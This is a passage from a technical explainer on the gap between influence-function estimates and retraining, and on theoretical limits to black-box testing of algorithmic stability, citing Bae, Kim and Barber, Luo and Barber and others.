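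- *Proximity gap*: damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't have.
- *Non-convergence gap*: if training stopped early, retraining from the trained weights also continues the unfinished training.
- *Linearisation error*: the formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- *Solver error*: the product with H⁻¹ is only approximate.

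The non-convergence gap can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose we fit the three-point line by gradient descent from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.05, and stop after two steps, at 0.87. If we then drop (3, 4) and train to convergence, the slope rises to 1, because it was still increasing when we stopped. The influence formula predicts a fall of 0.30. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the removal's effect, and the rise comes from the extra training.

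Bae and colleagues tested several kinds of network, removing 20 random training examples one at a time for each. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the networks, the first three parts dominated, and the other two, which are the actual approximation errors, were usually at least ten times smaller. Weight decay reduced every part. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

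They concluded that the formula is an accurate estimate of something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of starting at the trained weights and minimising the sum of three terms:

1. The average distance between the new and the old predictions on the training set. For squared error this is the squared difference.
2. Minus 1/m times the loss at the removed point.
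3. A damping penalty on the distance between the new and the old weights.

The network therefore fits one point slightly worse while its other predictions change as little as possible. For the fully trained three-point line without damping, this minimum is at a slope of exactly 1, the same slope that retraining gives. For networks, the minimum differs from the result of retraining. The table gives the correlation between the formula's predicted changes in test loss and three kinds of measured change, for networks trained on MNIST.

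| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship. The two larger values in the first column probably reflect a few extreme points, since the corresponding rank correlations are 0.01 and −0.07. The correlations in the last column are much stronger, though the rank correlation for LeNet is only 0.52. The contrast with Koh and Liang's 0.86 is partly because they removed the most influential points, whose effects are large enough to stand out from the training noise. The effect of a random point can easily disappear in that noise.

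Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact effect of retraining. Koh and Liang had flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then checked the emails in order of each one's estimated influence on its own loss. They found the flipped labels sooner this way than by checking the emails with the highest training loss first. Measuring stability does require the effect of retraining, because the definitions compare two trained predictors. A small estimated influence does not show that a network retrained without the point would be nearly the same.

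Later work has largely adopted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models and replaces H with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the curvature that comes from the slope of the network's output and drops the part that can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal version as the remedy. The proximal version makes the estimate well defined for a network that has not converged, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to the result of retraining.

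### Following the training run

Another way to close the gap is to account for the training procedure. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) distinguish estimators that use only the gradients at the end of training, such as influence functions, from those that use gradients throughout training.

In principle, one can treat the final weights as a function of how much point i counts in the loss and differentiate through every training step. In the earlier two-step run, now with a hundred copies of each of the three points, removing one copy of (3, 4) and retraining lowers the final slope by 0.00445. The derivative through both steps predicts a drop of 0.00443. The influence formula, applied at the final slope, predicts 0.00299, which is a third too small. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from stopping early.

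TracIn, one of the methods that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, needs less computation. It adds up the effects of an example's own gradient steps, using weights saved during training. In the two-step run, this sum for the removed copy is 0.0063, which is 42 per cent too large because it leaves out how the second step partly undoes the copy's effect on the first.

Fitting the three-point line is a convex problem, so small changes stay small. In a deep network they can grow, as in the one-bit experiments, so a derivative through the training run can be enormous, and it describes only changes far smaller than removing a training point. Hammoudeh and Lowd's definitions fix the random seed, so an estimate for one seed does not give the average effect over seeds. Averaging the derivatives from runs with different seeds could recover that average, but if the derivatives are large and differ in sign,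 this would take many runs, and the method was meant to avoid repeated training.

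## Whether stability can be established by testing

Influence estimates and retraining experiments describe the effect of removing particular points from a particular training set. Guarantees about the generalisation gap or cross-validation require the algorithm to be stable on training sets not yet drawn. A proof can establish this for a support vector machine, but if an algorithm is too complicated to analyse, the remaining option is to test it by running it many times. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, showed that such tests can prove very little unless the tester has many times more data than the algorithm trains on.

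### The property and the rules

Kim and Barber call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if retraining it with the same random seed but without one of its m random training points changes its prediction on a fresh input by more than ε with probability at most δ. This resembles hypothesis stability, but it concerns predictions instead of losses, and it limits how often large changes occur instead of their average size. For example, the single-nearest-neighbour rule trained on 1,000 points with coin-flip labels is (0, 0.0005)-stable.

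The tester has N labelled points from the source. They may train the algorithm on any data, including resampled or simulated data, and choose each training set based on earlier results. They may run the algorithm as often as they like but may not read its code. For every algorithm and source, if the algorithm is not (ε, δ)-stable, the probability that the tester declares it stable must be at most α. The power of a test is the probability that it declares a stable algorithm stable.

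### Testing on separate blocks

The simplest test splits the data into blocks of m points. For each block, the tester trains one model on all m points and another without the last point, then compares their predictions on a new unlabelled input.

Take m = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, and suppose the tester has 10,000 points, which make ten blocks. An algorithm is just over the limit if it has slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of a large change. About 35 per cent of the time, such an algorithm shows no large change in any of the ten blocks. To keep false declarations of stability at 10 per cent, the tester therefore has to accept at random only 0.1/0.35, or 29 per cent, of the results with no large change. An algorithm whose predictions never change then passes only 29 per cent of the time.

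If δ* is the true probability of a large change, the power of this test is

α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(N/m)

as long as there are too few blocks for a clean result to be sufficient by itself.

| Labelled points N | Blocks of 1,000 | Power if predictions never change | Power if they change 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 17% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 29% | 17% |
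| 20,000 | 20 | 82% | 29% |

With one block, the test is hardly better than declaring 10 per cent of algorithms stable at random. The test needs 22 blocks to pass a perfectly stable algorithm every time, or 299 blocks if δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05.

### The label that never appears

The block test looks wasteful, because it uses each labelled point in only one block and trains only twice per block. Kim and Barber proved that no valid test can have more power than the formula above, however many extra runs it makes. The proof builds an unstable algorithm that the tester can't distinguish from the stable one. For the example with m = 1,000 and an algorithm whose predictions never change, it goes as follows:

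1. Labels can be any real number, and even an endless series of runs uses only countably many of them. Some label y* therefore has probability zero of ever appearing in the test.
2. Alter the algorithm so that, if it trains on exactly 1,000 points and one of them has the label y*, its prediction is more than ε above anything it would have predicted with one point removed. Otherwise it behaves as before.
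3. Alter the source so that slightly more than one point in 9,500 has the label y*. Just over 10 per cent of training sets of 1,000 points then contain it, so the altered algorithm is not (ε, 0.1)-stable. A valid test may pass it at most 10 per cent of the time.
4. A sample of 1,000 points from the altered source contains no y* about 90 per cent of the time, and every run then goes exactly as it would with the original algorithm and source. The test can therefore pass the original at most 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent, of the time.

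With 10,000 points, the label is absent from 35 per cent of samples, which gives the 29 per cent in the table.

Nobody would write the altered algorithm on purpose, but the runs can't rule it out. A tester who could rule it out from other knowledge would escape the limit. Knowing what kind of predictor the algorithm returns isn't enough. Kim and Barber show that a limit of the same form holds even if the algorithm returns only linear functions, or only constants, and the tester can read the formula of each one. The algorithm could still respond to y* by returning a different constant.

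How much the limit matters depends on the purpose of the test. With 100,000 points, a researcher can split the data into 100 blocks and learn a lot about an algorithm's stability at m = 1,000. But justifying a prediction interval based on leave-one-out errors requires stability at the size of the whole data set, so there is only one block to test on.

Stability can get worse with more training data, even for ordinary algorithms, as double descent shows. A minimum-norm linear model with 5,000 features is least stable with about 5,000 training points, so a test with 1,000 points would overestimate its stability at 5,000.

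### Limited computing

The argument about y* requires infinitely many possible labels or inputs. If both are finite, a tester with unlimited time could try every possible data set. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, therefore added a budget B, the total number of training points that the tester can feed to the algorithm over all runs. Three limits then apply at once:

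- *Runs.* The power is at most the same formula with B/m in place of N/m.
- *Labels.* The power is at most the original formula divided by 1 − B/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels.
- *Inputs.* A similar limit holds with the number of possible inputs in place of |Y|. It counts unlabelled points as well as labelled ones, and replaces δ with δ + 1/m.

The number of training runs limits what a test can establish, because a randomised algorithm may be unstable on only some random seeds. Suppose it is unstable on 10 per cent of seeds, and the tester doesn't know which. Ten runs at full size miss all of those seeds 35 per cent of the time. So a tester who can train on only ten times m points in total can pass a perfectly stable randomised algorithm at most 29 per cent of the time, however much data they have. For large networks, where every run takes a lot of computation, this limit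 may matter more than the shortage of data. Luo and Barber prove nearly the same limit for algorithms without randomness, provided that no single data point is very common.

The other two limits disappear only when the tester has enough computation to try practically everything. With two labels and 20 yes/no features, there are about a million possible inputs, and 2,000 runs on 1,000 points each could include them all. With 100 yes/no features there are about 10³⁰, and the amount of computation makes no practical difference. Luo and Barber conclude that if data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that is valid for every algorithm. They leave open whether a test can reach their limit when the tester can complete a large part of the search.

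Held-out data can measure the error of one trained predictor, but black-box tests of an algorithm's average error over training sets face a limit similar to the one on testing stability. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) shows this limit and finds that it remains even if the algorithm is assumed to be stable.

### What retraining can show

Retraining can prove that an algorithm is unstable in the worst case. If removing one point changes the loss on some example by 0.3 (averaged over seeds if the algorithm is randomised), then β is at least 0.3. The experiments with random labels similarly gave a lower bound on s. One large change doesn't show that large changes are common.

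Retraining can also settle questions about a single data set. With a fixed seed and reproducible arithmetic, removing each of 1,000 points in turn takes 1,001 training runs and gives the exact effect of every removal on any chosen prediction. Removing only a random sample of the points gives an estimate. If a tester removes 100 random points, one at a time, and a certain prediction never changes, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 28 of the 1,000 points would change it. Any of those points could have a large effect, so the sample gives little information about the maximum.

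Experiments on sampled data can't give an upper limit on β, because uniform stability also covers training sets that the data source never produces. Kim and Barber call it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference for this reason. Their formula shows that testing can't reliably establish even the weaker claim that a change larger than ε has probability zero. This claim corresponds to δ = 0, where the test's power is at most α for any amount of data. A tester could match that by ignoring the data and declaring stability at random with probability α.

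### Reading the training code

One way around the limit is to stop treating the algorithm as a black box. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* does this with Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks a range of possible training runs at once. Suppose the first step averages 100 gradients, each clipped to lie between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. Replacing one example changes each coordinate of the average by at most 0.02, so with a step size of 0.1 each weight ends the step within 0.002 of its observed value. The next step has to allow for every weight value in that interval as well as for the replaced example, so the interval grows. The final intervals contain the result of every run in which at most one training point is different, including replacements nobody tested.

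This calculation certifies stability around the observed data set. To extend the result to other data sets from the same source, the method repeats the calculation with k points replaced, for several values of k, and multiplies each result by e^(−k/√m), where m is the number of training points. With 1,000 training points, the result for k = 32 is multiplied by 0.36 and the result for k = 100 by 0.04. The largest of these discounted values can change only slightly when one training point changes, so its value on the observed data is unlikely to be far below its average over data sets. Multiplying the observed value by 3.9 gives a bound on the average generalisation gap that holds with 95 per cent probability.

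The method does not require convexity or smoothness, but the certified range of the loss must stay finite even if every training point is replaced. The certificates loosen with more layers and longer training because the intervals grow, and a loose certificate does not show that the algorithm is unstable. In experiments on toy data, images and small classifiers that use language-model embeddings, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provably valid ones. Bounds that replace unknown constants with numerical estimates were sometimes as tight, but one based on Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound repeatedly fell below the true gap, so estimating a stability constant can make a valid bound invalid.

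### Weaker goals and built-in stability

Kim and Barber suggest a property that is easier to test. Prediction intervals based on leave-one-out errors only need the algorithm to be stable on the observed data when one new point is added. An algorithm that reacts to a rare label would be unstable in this sense only if the label appeared in more than a share δ of all points, and a sample of 1,000 points would then almost certainly contain it. This makes a useful test more plausible, but nobody has produced one in this framework. Luo and Barber suggest studying algorithms that are only partly unknown, such as a complicated procedure that builds features for a simple regression.

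Many theorists assume stability. Lei describes it as a natural condition that reasonable procedures often satisfy. The examples with proofs, such as nearest neighbours, ridge regression and SGD under suitable conditions, are all algorithms whose workings are known.

A learning algorithm designed to be stable doesn't need to be tested for stability. *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* shows how to turn an optimiser for smooth convex losses into a uniformly stable learning algorithm. The stability comes from an added penalty that curves upwards, as it does for SVMs, so the optimiser can be a black box. The method's guarantee on test error is the best possible up to a constant factor, but the loss has to be convex.

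Without convexity, the guarantees are weaker. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2026) gives a scheme for making differentially private versions of arbitrary functions when nobody knows how much one record can change the result. The scheme needs less data if it can evaluate the function more often, and the paper proves that this trade-off is nearly optimal.

Averaging over subsamples also makes any base algorithm more stable, including one that reacts to y*. For outputs between 0 and 1, m = 1,000 training points and subsamples of 500 points, the bagging theorem of Soloff and colleagues implies that removing a random point changes the averaged prediction by more than 0.05 with probability at most about 0.1. Confirming the same property by black-box testing could take 22,000 labelled points. Barber and Samworth extend the idea to other kinds of averaging, such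 as training on many noisy copies of the data. If the noise is large enough to hide the difference between the original and changed data, their bound limits the average squared change in the output for any base algorithm.
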